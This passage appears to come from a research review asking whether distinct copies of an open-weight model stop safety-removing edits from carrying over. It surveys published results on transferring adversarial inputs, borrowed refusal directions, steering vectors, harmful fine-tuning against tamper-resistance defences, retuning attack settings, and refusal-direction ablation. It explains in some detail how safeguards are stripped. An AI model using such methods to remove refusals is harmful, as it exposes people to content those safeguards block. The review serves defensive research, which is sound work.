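The team made ten copies with each method and tried three attacks on every pair. One image set showed everyday objects and animals, and the other showed German traffic signs. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of attacks that succeeded on the first copy and also worked on the second.

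| How the copies were made | Objects and animals | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.5–27.0% | 5.4–7.8% |
| Shuffled scores | 20.5–34.0% | 7.9–19.8% |
| Random patterns, simpler design | 39.1–47.7% | 13.5–28.4% |
| Random patterns, best design | 2.5–9.2% | 0.5–8.4% |
| Best design plus separate training | 2.5–5.3% | 0.1–2.3% |

The often-quoted fall to 0.5% is the best result for one attack on one set of images, the traffic signs. The figure for separately trained copies under that attack is 6.5% in the paper's abstract and 7.0% in its detailed results. Against another attack on the signs, the best rewriter did slightly worse than separate training (8.4% versus 7.8%). The other two rewriters did worse than separate training in nearly every test. Copies built on one original inherit its weaknesses, and a random change to the output does not necessarily hide them. The best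 design reduced accuracy only slightly, from 96.3% to 94.5% on the objects and animals and by half a percentage point on the signs.

Much of this protection depends on the attacker being unable to inspect the model. Someone with the weights could find the added component and delete it, leaving the original classifier. That classifier is identical in every buyer's copy, so a finished edit to its parameters would work on all of them. The design that best keeps malicious inputs from carrying over between copies would therefore do almost nothing to stop finished edits from doing so. Even with malicious inputs, attackers who pooled several copies did steadily better in the team's own trial.

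### Retraining with a new seed

A weight holder can also craft malicious inputs by computing gradients on a full model, which Zhang's buyer could not do. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied such an attacker in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Their target was Magika, a small neural network that Gmail used to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. A misidentified file goes to the wrong scanner and may get through. Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was running the same ones. They adapted a method invented for language models, where it finds text that makes a chatbot comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

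With access to Magika's weights, the researchers could fool it about 90% of the time by changing ten bytes of a file. The obvious remedy was for Google to keep a private version retrained with a different random seed. Attacks developed on one such model still worked on another 35% of the time, so retraining helps but is a poor defense.

The protection also weakened quickly when the attacker trained several substitutes and looked for an input change that fooled all of them at once. Such a change is more likely to exploit something that every model trained on this kind of data has learned, instead of a quirk of one copy. Adding one substitute helped noticeably, and with more, the attack succeeded almost as often as it did with the target's own weights.

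The 35% here is hard to compare with the 5 to 8% that Zhang and colleagues mostly saw for separately trained copies, because the tasks and attacks differ so much. But a recipient of open weights is more like the attacker in the Gmail study, who can take gradients through a whole model and train others.

Nasr and colleagues went on to try stronger kinds of variation:

- Changing which parts of the file the private model reads made transfer much harder, until the attacker trained up to 4,096 substitutes with different guesses and passed 90% again.
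- Training the public model so that its gradients pointed away from the private model's also helped, but only against attackers with few substitutes.
- Scrambling the file's bytes with a secret key before the network reads them worked far better. The attacker trained 512 substitutes with other keys, and even with 50 bytes changed the attack succeeded only about 20% of the time.

The last of these is the most encouraging result for per-recipient variants, because the substitutes differed from the target much as one recipient's copy would differ from another's. Google put the defense into Gmail. The scrambling was a single round of AES, a standard cipher that normally uses ten or more, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added rounds. They suspect that the defense works because file types look so different that a network can still tell them apart after scrambling, and they are unsure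 whether it would work for harder tasks. Language is presumably much harder than identifying file types. The key also does not stop someone from attacking the copy they hold, since the copy needs the key to run. Nasr and colleagues accept that an attacker with full access to the target could still succeed.

### New versions after a leak

In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) considered an even stronger attacker. In their scenario, a company runs one version of an image classifier at a time. When someone steals it, the company switches to a new version, and the thief uses the complete weights of every stolen version to attack the current one.

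Adding irrelevant images to the training data makes the versions differ. The network represents the extra images for a class similarly, so they shift its representation of that class in an arbitrary direction, and a different set of images shifts it in another direction. The researchers trained 50 candidates for each task and then picked versions one by one, each time choosing the candidate that best resisted attacks built on all the versions already stolen.

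This worked well between any two versions, with little loss of accuracy. On average, 19% of attacks carried over for the objects and animals, 13% for photographs of skin lesions and 2% for faces. Attacks built on all the earlier versions together succeeded more often, reaching 75.2% by the eighth version of the object classifier.

A simplified mathematical case from Ding and colleagues helps explain the difference. A straight line separates two clusters of points, and an attacker can push any point a short distance, so only points near the line can be pushed across it. If the first version's line tilts one way and the second's tilts the other, the developer can arrange that no point is within reach of both lines, so no attack carries over. A third line must also tilt one way or the other, so it shares some vulnerable points with one of the first two. In their example, the guaranteed ceiling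 on transfer rises from zero with two versions to 17% with four. Real classifiers can differ in far more dimensions, but the results suggest that there is still a limit to how many versions can avoid sharing vulnerabilities.

Adding a filter that recognises attacks made on earlier versions reduced the 75.2% to 22.5%. The filter wouldn't stop someone tampering with their own copy, because they would switch it off, but a victim of malicious inputs has good reason to leave it on.

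Unlike a developer of per-recipient variants, the company in this scenario knows exactly which versions the attacker has when it chooses a new one. If hundreds of variants are in circulation from the start, the developer would have to choose them all so that each withstands attacks developed on any combination of the others. Even with eight versions, training the candidates was too demanding for Ding and colleagues to test their method on large image collections.

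These studies make it plausible that variation between copies of a language model could make a malicious prompt work less reliably. They give less reason to expect that variation would protect against someone who had collected several copies.

### Borrowed refusal directions

The simplest finished edit is a refusal direction, a single list of numbers. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether one model's refusal direction works on another. They were studying what happens when a developer turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a chat model that follows some instructions and refuses others.

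They removed various directions from the activations of three chat models and gave each model 100 harmful requests. The table shows the share of answers that began with a stock refusal phrase.

| Chat model | No edit | Its own direction removed | Its base model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

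Removing the direction borrowed from the base model barely worked on Gemma and Llama, even though each chat model was made from that base model. On the small Qwen model, it worked almost as well as removing the model's own direction. Du and colleagues still count Qwen as a failed transfer, partly because adding the borrowed direction made the model refuse harmless requests 27% of the time, compared with 68% for its own. The removal result is the relevant one for tampering, so for that purpose the edit did transfer to Qwen.

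A base model is an odd source for a refusal direction, so the two failures are less encouraging for variation than they look. The Llama base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests to begin with, and removing its own direction lowered that only to 17%. The calculation may never have found a proper refusal direction. If so, the direction's failure on the chat model is weak evidence about how well a good one transfers.

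Llama allows a better comparison, because Du and colleagues also took a direction from Tulu 3 SFT, which other researchers had trained from the same Llama base on their own examples. Tulu and Llama's official chat model therefore share a base but learned to refuse independently, like two variants with separately trained safeguards. Removing Tulu's direction from the official model cut refusals from 0.98 to 0.36. Removing the model's own direction cut them much further, but a rate of 0.36 would still leave most harmful requests without a refusal. Oddly, removing Tulu's direction from Tulu itself cut refusals only from 0.99 to 0.79. One pair of models is too few to establish whether directions carry over between variants, and counting stock phrases does not show whether the answers were useful.

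An edit may also transfer from one model to another but not in reverse. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which a chat model's refusal direction did work on its base model. So when an edit from *Q* fails on *P*, the developer cannot assume that an edit from *P* will fail on *Q*.

If the holder of *Q* removes a borrowed direction that makes an angle *θ* with *Q*'s own refusal direction, the gap between *Q*'s average activations on harmful and harmless prompts shrinks to sin *θ* times its former size. About 44% of the gap remains when the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, 87% when it is 0.5, and over 99% when it is 0.1. Refusal need not fall in proportion, because a model may stop refusing well before the gap has closed. But a direction that is only roughly right may leave a good part of the safeguard in place. This fits the Llama result, where the base model's direction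 had very little in common with the chat model's.

Some features change less than this between the base and chat versions of a model. Du and colleagues found that the direction separating true statements from false ones was nearly the same in both versions of Llama. Using the base model's truth direction to flip the chat model's judgments worked about as well as using the chat model's own, with differences of at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete flip. The two versions also stored facts in nearly the same places. Models seem to acquire these features during the long first stage of training, and later training mostly preserves them. Models learn refusal later, so a developer might be able to vary it without repeating the expensive first stage. But the copies would still be alike in almost every other way, and an edit that relied on those shared features would have a good chance of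 carrying over.

### Edits reused on close relatives

Steering vectors support this. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations to encourage some behavior, and a refusal direction can serve as one. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made theirs with a short training run that adjusts only the vector to make the model more likely to give one kind of answer and less likely to give the opposite kind.

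Vectors made on the chat version of Llama 2 worked strongly when added, unaltered, to two related models. One was Vicuna, which other developers had trained from Llama 2 on conversations that users had shared. The other was a Chinese chat model made by training a low-rank adapter on top of Llama 2's chat version. On the Chinese model, the vectors worked with questions in Chinese, though they were made from examples that were all in English.

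The behaviors reported to transfer are personas, such as power-seeking or wealth-seeking, and not compliance with harmful requests. But on the original Llama 2, a vector made in the same way raised the share of malicious questions answered from 0% to 73%, so the method can attack a safeguard. Variants made by training a small adapter for each recipient would be about as closely related as Llama 2 and the Chinese model, which looks like too little difference to rely on.

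The other common finished edit is a weight difference. An adapter is effectively a weight difference too, so what holds for one should largely hold for the other. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) added the weight difference between the chat and base versions of Llama 3.0 to the base version of Llama 3.1, aiming to save developers from repeating their fine-tuning for each new base model. The resulting model scored 83.3% on a test of following instructions, compared with 36.4% for the unmodified base model and 80.5% for Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1. The transfer was somewhat less effective on school mathematics, where it raised the score from 56.6% to 79.8%, compared with 86.5% for Meta's chat version.

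Another of their tests is closer to tampering, because it transfers an edit from one finished chat model to another. Fine-tuning the chat version of Llama 3.0 on Turkish raised its score on a Turkish exam from 30.8% to 43.2%. Adding the same weight changes to the chat version of Llama 3.1 raised its score from 27.7% to the same 43.2%. The Malagasy edit raised Llama 3.1's score by about five points. The Sinhala edit didn't raise its score, but Llama 3.1 already did better in Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

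Lin and colleagues then looked for the point at which this stops working. OLMo 2 is a language model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. The team took five, fine-tuned each on the same mathematics problems, and tried every snapshot's edit on every other. The last snapshot scored 65.5% on school mathematics before any edit:

| Edit added to the last snapshot | Score |
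|---|---|
| From the first snapshot, about a third of the way through the main stage of training | 19.6% |
| From the second, about two thirds of the way through | 17.3% |
| From the third, at the end of the main stage | 70.3% |
| From the fourth, halfway through the short final stage | 77.1% |
| None; fine-tuned directly | 75.5% |

Applying a closely related variant's edit to the last snapshot worked slightly better than fine-tuning that snapshot directly, but a distantly related variant's edit severely damaged it. The direction of transfer mattered here too, since the third snapshot's edit helped the last snapshot but not the reverse.

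A failed edit can still help an attacker. When Lin and colleagues further trained the model that had dropped to 19.6%, it reached 78.6%, higher than direct fine-tuning achieved. But this requires the holder to run a training procedure on the copy, so the borrowed edit is only a head start.

These scores all measure abilities, not refusal, so edits that remove a safeguard could transfer better or worse. But the reason weight differences transfer doesn't depend on the behavior they change, so the pattern is likely to be similar.

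### How different is different enough?

That reason can be stated fairly exactly. Let *d* be the finished edit and *F* the amount by which it lowers the attacker's loss on *P*. Suppose also that the gradient changes by at most *β* for each unit of distance moved through the space of parameters. Then on another copy *Q*, the edit lowers the loss by at least

*F* − *β* × ‖*Q* − *P*‖ × ‖*d*‖

where ‖*Q* − *P*‖ is the distance between the copies and ‖*d*‖ is the size of the edit. If the copies are close enough, the second term is smaller than *F* and the edit must do some good on *Q*. As they move apart the guarantee weakens and then disappears.

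In the model with two parameters, an edit worked out on one copy carries over to a nearby copy but not to a distant one. Adding 0.414 to both parameters of the copy at (1, 1) raises its output from about 1 to the attacker's target of 2. The copy at (1.1, 0.91) also gives an output of about 1, and the same edit raises it to about 2. The copy at (−1, −1) gives an output of 1 too, but it is much further from (1, 1), and the same edit lowers its output to 0.34.

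Distance alone cannot explain when transfer works, because the formula shows only that it works between nearby models, not that it fails between distant ones. Lin and colleagues think transfer depends on whether the two models are linearly connected, meaning that blending their weights in any proportion gives a model that still works. Roughly, two such models sit in the same valley of the loss, and a change in weights that lowers the loss of one tends to lower the loss of the other. On this view, the OLMo snapshots from early and late in training sit in different valleys, while the two Llama releases share one.

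How differently two copies behave is therefore a poor guide to whether edits carry over between them. Llama 3.0 and 3.1 give different answers and get different scores, yet edits carry over between them surprisingly well. Two copies that differ only in the order of their neurons give identical answers, but an edit made for one can be useless on the other.

For a developer who only wants to stop finished edits from carrying over between copies, rearranging the parameters is more attractive than retraining. Another round of late training takes compute and may leave the copies in the same low-loss region. Repeating the main stage of training would separate them, but it is too expensive for most large models. Rearranging the parameters takes almost no compute and can move a copy far in parameter space.

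Reordering a model's parts blocks a finished edit only if it changes the numbers that the edit uses. Each layer of a language model has internal neurons and also passes a list of activations to the next layer. If the developer reorders only the internal neurons, that list stays the same. A weight difference that touches those neurons would then fail, but a refusal direction, which lies in the list, would fit as well as before. To defeat both, the developer has to reorder the list too, consistently through the whole model.

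### Translating an edit from one copy to another

Someone who holds both copies may be able to undo the rearrangement by working out which parts correspond. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) match the units of two separately trained models so that weight differences from one can be applied to the other. They report transferring fine-tuning to a new release with no training or data.

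For directions and steering vectors, the holder can learn a map from one copy's activations to the other's. They run the same text through both copies, record the activations at some layer, and fit a matrix *M* and a fixed list of numbers *c* so that

activation in *Q* ≈ *M* × (activation in *P*) + *c*

Determining the map takes little text. If each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, then 4,097 suitably varied pairs are enough in principle, and each word or word fragment supplies one pair. In practice the holder would want several times as many to average out errors, which would take no more text than a short book.

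Once the holder has the map, they can easily translate a refusal direction from *P* to *Q*. The direction is a difference between two averages, so *c* cancels and *P*'s direction *r* becomes *Mr* in *Q*. In the earlier example with two swapped neurons, *M* is the matrix that swaps them, and it turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), the same direction that a fresh calculation on *Q* would give. The translated direction is also correct whenever the developer made *Q* by reordering, rotating or rescaling *P*'s activations, because the map is then exact, so keeping such a change secret gives no lasting protection against someone who can run both copies.

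The map is less reliable when the copies differ in how they refuse. Suppose the developer has trained *Q* to refuse using a feature that *P*'s refusals don't use. A map fitted on everyday text would correctly find the counterpart in *Q* of *P*'s refusal direction, but *Q*'s refusals would no longer depend on it. Fitting the map on harmful prompts as well might help, if a single matrix can describe both kinds of text. The map would still miss any part of *Q*'s safeguard that those prompts don't activate.

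Learning a map also requires measuring *Q*, so the attacker loses the main convenience of a finished edit, which is being able to apply it without studying the new copy. Mapping a refusal direction is pointless, because the attacker could run the prompts needed to fit the map through *Q* and calculate its own direction from them, without using *P*. A map is worth learning only when the original edit took a lot of compute to produce, as a long fine-tuning run would, and recomputing it on *Q* would take more compute than translating it.

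## Does one fine-tuning procedure work on differently safeguarded models?

Rerunning harmful fine-tuning on a new copy takes more compute than reusing an edit, but it works on almost every safeguarded model researchers have tried, often with no change to the procedure. Some defences reduce the harm or leave the attacked model less capable, and one held up well on one model. Much of this resistance shrinks when the attacker trains longer or searches for better settings.

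### Defended models as stand-ins for variants

The ideal experiment would make dozens of variants of one language model, each with a randomly chosen safeguard, and run the same fine-tuning attack on all of them. The closest available evidence comes from tests of defences against fine-tuning, in which researchers retrain one chat model in several ways meant to make its refusals harder to remove, then attack each version. These versions share an architecture and most of their training, but they have different parameters and refuse in somewhat different ways.

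These versions use different methods of defence, whereas per-recipient variants would probably come from one method and differ by a random choice made for each recipient. Two methods are likely to produce less similar safeguards than one method run twice, so a procedure that defeats several kinds of defence has passed a fairly demanding test of generality. But each developer wanted a model that resists fine-tuning in general, and did not try to make attacks that defeat one version fail on the others. The tests therefore don't rule out that a safeguard designed to make each attack work on only one copy could succeed.

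### How the defences work

Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences into two strategies. Anchoring defences are meant to stop the model from learning to comply, while self-destruction defences are meant to make that learning damage the model's general ability. The table covers the defences most relevant here.

| Defence | Strategy | What the developer trains the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Anchoring | Refuse despite small disturbances to its activations |
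| VAA | Anchoring | Refuse despite small changes to its weights, with extra training on the refusals it loses most easily |
| SAM-unlearning | Anchoring | Keep harmful answers improbable despite small changes to its weights |
| Booster | Anchoring | Learn little from one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning |
| TAR | Anchoring | Stay safe after a simulated attack of several steps |
| RepNoise | Anchoring | Produce activations resembling random noise on harmful material |
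| CTRAP | Self-destruction | Give a fixed error message in ordinary conversation after one simulated harmful step |
| SEAM | Self-destruction | Get worse at ordinary tasks as it gets better at harmful ones |
| SDD | Self-destruction | Answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text |

TAR is the most elaborate of the anchoring defences. The developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples for several steps, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the next attacked copy will be safer. This cycle repeats hundreds of times. A second loss term keeps the model's answers and activations on ordinary text close to what they were before this training.

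SEAM works on the gradients directly. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *h* the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. One small step of harmful fine-tuning, with step size *η*, changes the ordinary loss by about

−*η*(*g* · *h*)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, *g* · *h* is positive and the ordinary loss falls along with the harmful one. The developer trains the model so that the gradients point in opposing directions, which makes *g* · *h* negative, so the ordinary loss rises as the harmful loss falls.

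### What a new random seed can change

Early results for such defences looked promising. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) concluded that its method, TAR, was the first to withstand the kind of rigorous attack testing the paper described. It claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, across 28 attacks. TAR's main aim was to block knowledge useful for making weapons, and the paper reported only marginal gains from using it to protect refusals.

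Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the 28 attacks using the TAR developers' own code and model. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change, for example, the order of the training examples. They tested the model after each run with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. The developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. When repeated, each attack's best run scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The published figures fell within the range of the five runs, so they were genuine results that happened to favor the defense.

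RepNoise had a similar weakness. Its developers reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their code always presented those examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times, the worst run was almost as harmful as it was for the undefended model at two of the three step sizes.

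Other small changes also helped the attacker. A standard training program broke both defences more reliably than the developers' own programs did. TAR's developers had found that training a low-rank adapter largely defeated TAR, but only two of their 28 attacks used one, and they reported their main results as an average over all 28.

Qi and colleagues also examined why TAR resisted some attacks. In the first few training steps, the gradients were extremely large and the loss rose sharply instead of falling. They suspected that these large early updates were damaging the model, so they made the start of training gentler. The spike in loss largely disappeared, and the attack succeeded consistently. At least part of TAR's resistance therefore came from a mismatch between the model and the attacker's settings, which an attacker can correct by retuning.

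The defences also failed to remove the harmful information as their developers had hoped. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. The TAR model's score on the biology test also largely recovered after training on material that its developers had wanted it to keep.

For variants, the effect of the random seed matters most. An attack that works on copy *P* and fails on copy *Q* may look copy-specific when the attacker merely had an unlucky seed on *Q*. If each run on *Q* succeeds with probability 0.3, an attacker who tries five times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. To show that variation stops a procedure, a developer would have to repeat the attack several times on every copy tested.

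### The same attack on 24 defended models

Zloczower and colleagues tested an attack in which only the amount of training varies. They applied six of the defences in the table (all but TAR, RepNoise and SEAM) to four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, producing 24 defended models. They attacked these and the four undefended models with the same harmful examples and objective, at three step sizes, making three full passes through the examples.

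They saved each model at 21 points during the attack. At each point they gave it 1,000 new harmful requests and graded the answers with the StrongREJECT score. They also measured capability as the average share of correct answers on 600 multiple-choice questions from four tests.

All 72 attacks on defended models left the model more harmful than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, the rise came during the first pass through the examples, after about as much training as it took on the undefended model. On Llama 3.1, at the largest step size, the six different safeguards made almost no difference, even though nobody had adapted the attack to any of them. The defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528.

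The results were less uniform on the other models. These examples also come from the largest step size:

| Defence and model | StrongREJECT score | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
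| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack made Llama 2 with Vaccine more compliant and more capable. Zephyr with CTRAP lost about an eighth of its capability as it became compliant, so CTRAP partly worked as intended. Qwen3 with VAA lost more capability, falling to roughly the level of guessing on four-choice questions, so its compliance would be of little use to an attacker.

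VAA on Zephyr is the only clear case of a defence that held, and it held at all three step sizes. But even before any attack, the defended model scored 0.425 for capability, more than a third below ordinary Zephyr's 0.664, so legitimate users would have had a less capable model. VAA worked less well elsewhere, and on Llama 3.1 the attacked model ended up almost as harmful as one with no defence.

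The count of 72 out of 72 overstates how decisive the result is. It includes the three runs of VAA on Zephyr, where the score rose by at most 0.069. Zloczower and colleagues also used only one random seed and one set of examples, so the 72 runs amount to 24 models, each attacked at three step sizes. Another seed might have broken VAA on Zephyr, or failed to break a safeguard that this one broke. Still, an unchanged procedure clearly worked on most of these models.

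Measuring throughout the attack gives a fairer picture than testing only before and after, because harm can peak and then fall, as it did with VAA on Qwen3. *TamperTest*, another framework for testing resistance, also tracks safety and capability throughout the attack, and offers a single measure, the tamper resistance integral, for comparing models.

A smaller experiment is closer to the situation of variants, because every version came from the same model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports one fixed fine-tuning attack on Llama 3.1 and five defended versions of it:

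| Version of Llama 3.1 | Attack success rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% |
| SEAM | 73.4% |
| Booster | 71.8% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% |
| TAR | 50.4% |

The attack succeeded on at least half the requests for every version, with no retuning. TAR and Vaccine noticeably reduced its success rate, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* also reports that the TAR version scored 47% on a broad capability exam, compared with 68% for the undefended model.

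### Why resistance wears off

Zloczower and colleagues argue that all fifteen defences assume too limited an attacker, because an attacker can choose after release how long to train. The developer prepares for weight changes up to a certain size, for a short simulated attack, or for the activations and gradients the model has at release. Nothing maintains the protection once the attacker starts changing the weights.

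Suppose a developer defends against small weight changes by making the model safe everywhere within a distance *ρ* of the released weights, and each step of the attack moves the weights by at most *s*. The model is then guaranteed to stay safe for *ρ*/*s* steps. After that, the guarantee no longer applies, because the weights may have left the protected region.

The same reasoning applies to SEAM. The developer makes the harmful and ordinary gradients oppose each other at the released weights, but both gradients change as the weights move. After enough steps they may no longer oppose each other, which would let the attacker improve compliance without further damaging capability.

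This argument explains why resistance can wear off, but does not prove that it must. A model might happen to stay safe well outside the region its developer prepared for, and VAA on Zephyr may be an example. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that three passes through the data is a limited attack, so they cannot say whether VAA would survive a longer one.

A developer could respond by simulating longer attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a method called PATCHER that does this. The developer runs a long attack on the current model and records the total change in the weights, *d*. If *S*(*w*) is the loss on safe answers for a model with weights *w*, the developer then trains the model to reduce

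*α* *S*(*w* + *d*) + (1 − *α*) *S*(*w*)

where *α* sets the balance between staying safe after the attack and being safe before it. Long simulated attacks are expensive, so the developer reuses *d* for several training steps before computing a new one. In other words, *d* is a finished edit, and the developer can reuse it only because the model has changed so little in the meantime.

The analysis behind PATCHER also shows how the attacker's freedom to keep training works against the developer. Ideally, the developer would follow the gradient that makes the model safer after the real attack, but has to estimate it from a simulated one. If the real attack takes *T* steps and the simulation takes *K*, with *K* no larger than *T*, the relative error in the estimate is at most about

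*η*[*M*₁*T* + *M*₂*G*(*T* − *K*)]

for a small step size *η*. Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ limit how fast the harmful and safe gradients can change, and *G* limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one. A longer simulation reduces the second term, which disappears when *K* equals *T*. The first term remains and grows with every step the attacker takes. Because this is only an upper limit on the error, a larger value doesn't prove that the defence will fail, but it does mean that the developer has less assurance against longer attacks.

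PATCHER worked considerably better than older defences in some tests. The researchers fine-tuned every weight of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using three sets of harmful examples, and measured how often the attacks succeeded on three sets of requests. With one set of examples, the attack success rate on one set of requests was 18% for PATCHER, compared with 56% for ordinary safety training. With another set of examples, the rates on the same requests were 71% and 76%. The paper's headline reductions of 53 to 68% over the next-best method all come from the more favorable set of examples. For the least favorable set, the reductions were 6 to 38%. Simulating longer attacks evidently helps, but how much depends on data that the attacker chooses.

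TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all of these tests, although it was the most resistant of the five defended versions of Llama 3.1. These results make it hard to rank defences by a single test, but they don't contradict each other, because the models and training details differed.

Another response is to restrict what the attacker can change. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers models in which the developer freezes, encrypts or otherwise protects a small group of parameters that matter for safety and leaves the rest open for training. Its threat model excludes attacks that delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, on the grounds that these take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. Its experiments cover only attackers with small training budgets. Such a defence might stop a casual user, but whoever holds the weights controls the training program and can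 unfreeze the frozen parameters.

### What retuning adds

Hossain and colleagues reran their automated search for settings with almost every pairing of model and attack, rather than keeping the attack unchanged. This search pushed the worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74 for all 21 models. The form of malicious fine-tuning made little difference, since six kinds averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models.

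Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, and the defences' developers had published their weights. Some of these developers had other attacks in mind, so their defences' weakness against fine-tuning is not very surprising. ReFAT simulates refusal ablation during training, and CRL aims mainly to resist malicious inputs. CRL's worst-case score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. CRL did reduce accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, after which the average score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 without the defence.

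TAR was the only one of the five to lower the worst case substantially, by 0.12, to about 0.76. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Scores from a second grading program also showed a benefit, and a larger one, averaging 0.41 after malicious attacks compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

This came with the steep loss of capability described earlier. Part of the loss was a failure to follow instructions, since the TAR model left out the letter of its chosen answer in 22% of its exam responses. But more lenient grading raised its score only from 18% to 24%, while the other four defended versions all scored at least 40%.

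Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, producing 21 more defended versions. Four of the seven, including Booster and SDD, left the average harm score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended result on both chat models. Two others reduced the Llama models' exam scores to below 10%, yet the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harm. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Some of these versions may be weaker than the defences' inventors intended. One defence showed no clear benefit even when the team ran its inventors' own code.

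Comparing the two studies gives a rough idea of how much retuning matters. On Llama 3.1, the unchanged attack that Zloczower and colleagues ran brought every defended model almost level with the undefended one, so searching for better settings could have helped little more than it would on an undefended model. Retuning can help more where an unchanged attack falls short. With TAR, the fixed attack on Llama 3.1 succeeded about a third less often than on the undefended model, while the search on Llama 3 reached a worst-case score only about a seventh lower. The models and measures differ, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the finding that gentler early steps overcame TAR's resistance.

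VAA on Zephyr would be a better test of retuning because it withstood the unchanged attack, but Hossain and colleagues did not test VAA. They also searched for settings separately for each model, so their results do not show how well the settings found for one version would work on another. This matters for per-recipient variants because a developer could use that measurement to estimate how much retuning each new copy would require.

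All the defended models in these experiments were small by current standards, with about eight billion parameters or fewer. Larger models do not appear harder to tamper with. In a shorter search, Hossain and colleagues raised an undefended 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter version under the same kind of attack.

Developers can search for better settings too. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a simplified version of TAR against a weakened attack that used little training and a small share of harmful examples. On Qwen3-8B, tuning Booster cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, even though the attacker could search again after the defence was tuned. Such a defence could be worthwhile against careless users or a small amount of contaminated data. Against the full-strength attack, every version, tuned or untuned, still scored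 at least 0.82.

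## Does one refusal-ablation procedure work on differently safeguarded models?

One refusal-ablation procedure works on most of the models researchers have tried, as long as the attacker calculates the refusal direction and chooses the settings separately for each model. A few models resisted it, but in most of those cases, changing the method or searching for longer reduced the resistance, or the defence had also made the model less useful.

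### The same calculation in 13 models

The method is based on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction controls refusal in each of 13 chat models. The models ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from four developers. Some had learned to refuse from example answers, and others from comparisons between better and worse answers.

The 13 directions are different vectors. One model's direction usually can't be subtracted from the activations of a much larger or smaller model, because their activation lists have different lengths. The calculation is general because it relies on a difference that refusal training normally produces. A model that refuses some requests and answers others has to process the two kinds differently, and this usually shows in its activations before the answer begins. Averaging over many requests cancels what is specific to each one, such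 as its topic, and leaves what the harmful ones have in common, whatever its direction in a particular model.

Each layer gives its own candidate direction, so the attacker has to choose one. Arditi and colleagues automated the choice by testing whether removing each candidate stopped refusals, whether adding it caused them, and how much removing it changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Selection took about an hour for the largest models. The best layer was about a quarter of the way through one model and more than three quarters of the way through another. Even within the Llama 2 family, it was about a quarter of the way through the largest version and two thirds of the way through the middle one. A layer that works on one model is therefore a poor guess for an unrelated model, although the best layers would probably be closer together in copies of a single model.

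The edit did little damage to most of the 13 models. Scores on five tests of general ability fell by less than a point on average, though one Qwen model lost 6.3 points in school mathematics. All 13 did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness. Other ablation programs can have larger side effects. In Young's earlier comparison of such programs, mathematics scores changed by anywhere from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the program and the model.

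Llama 2 at first looked like an exception. Its standard software places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation, and these instructions tell the model to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues measured the attack success rate with and without them:

| Edited model | With its system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
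| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |

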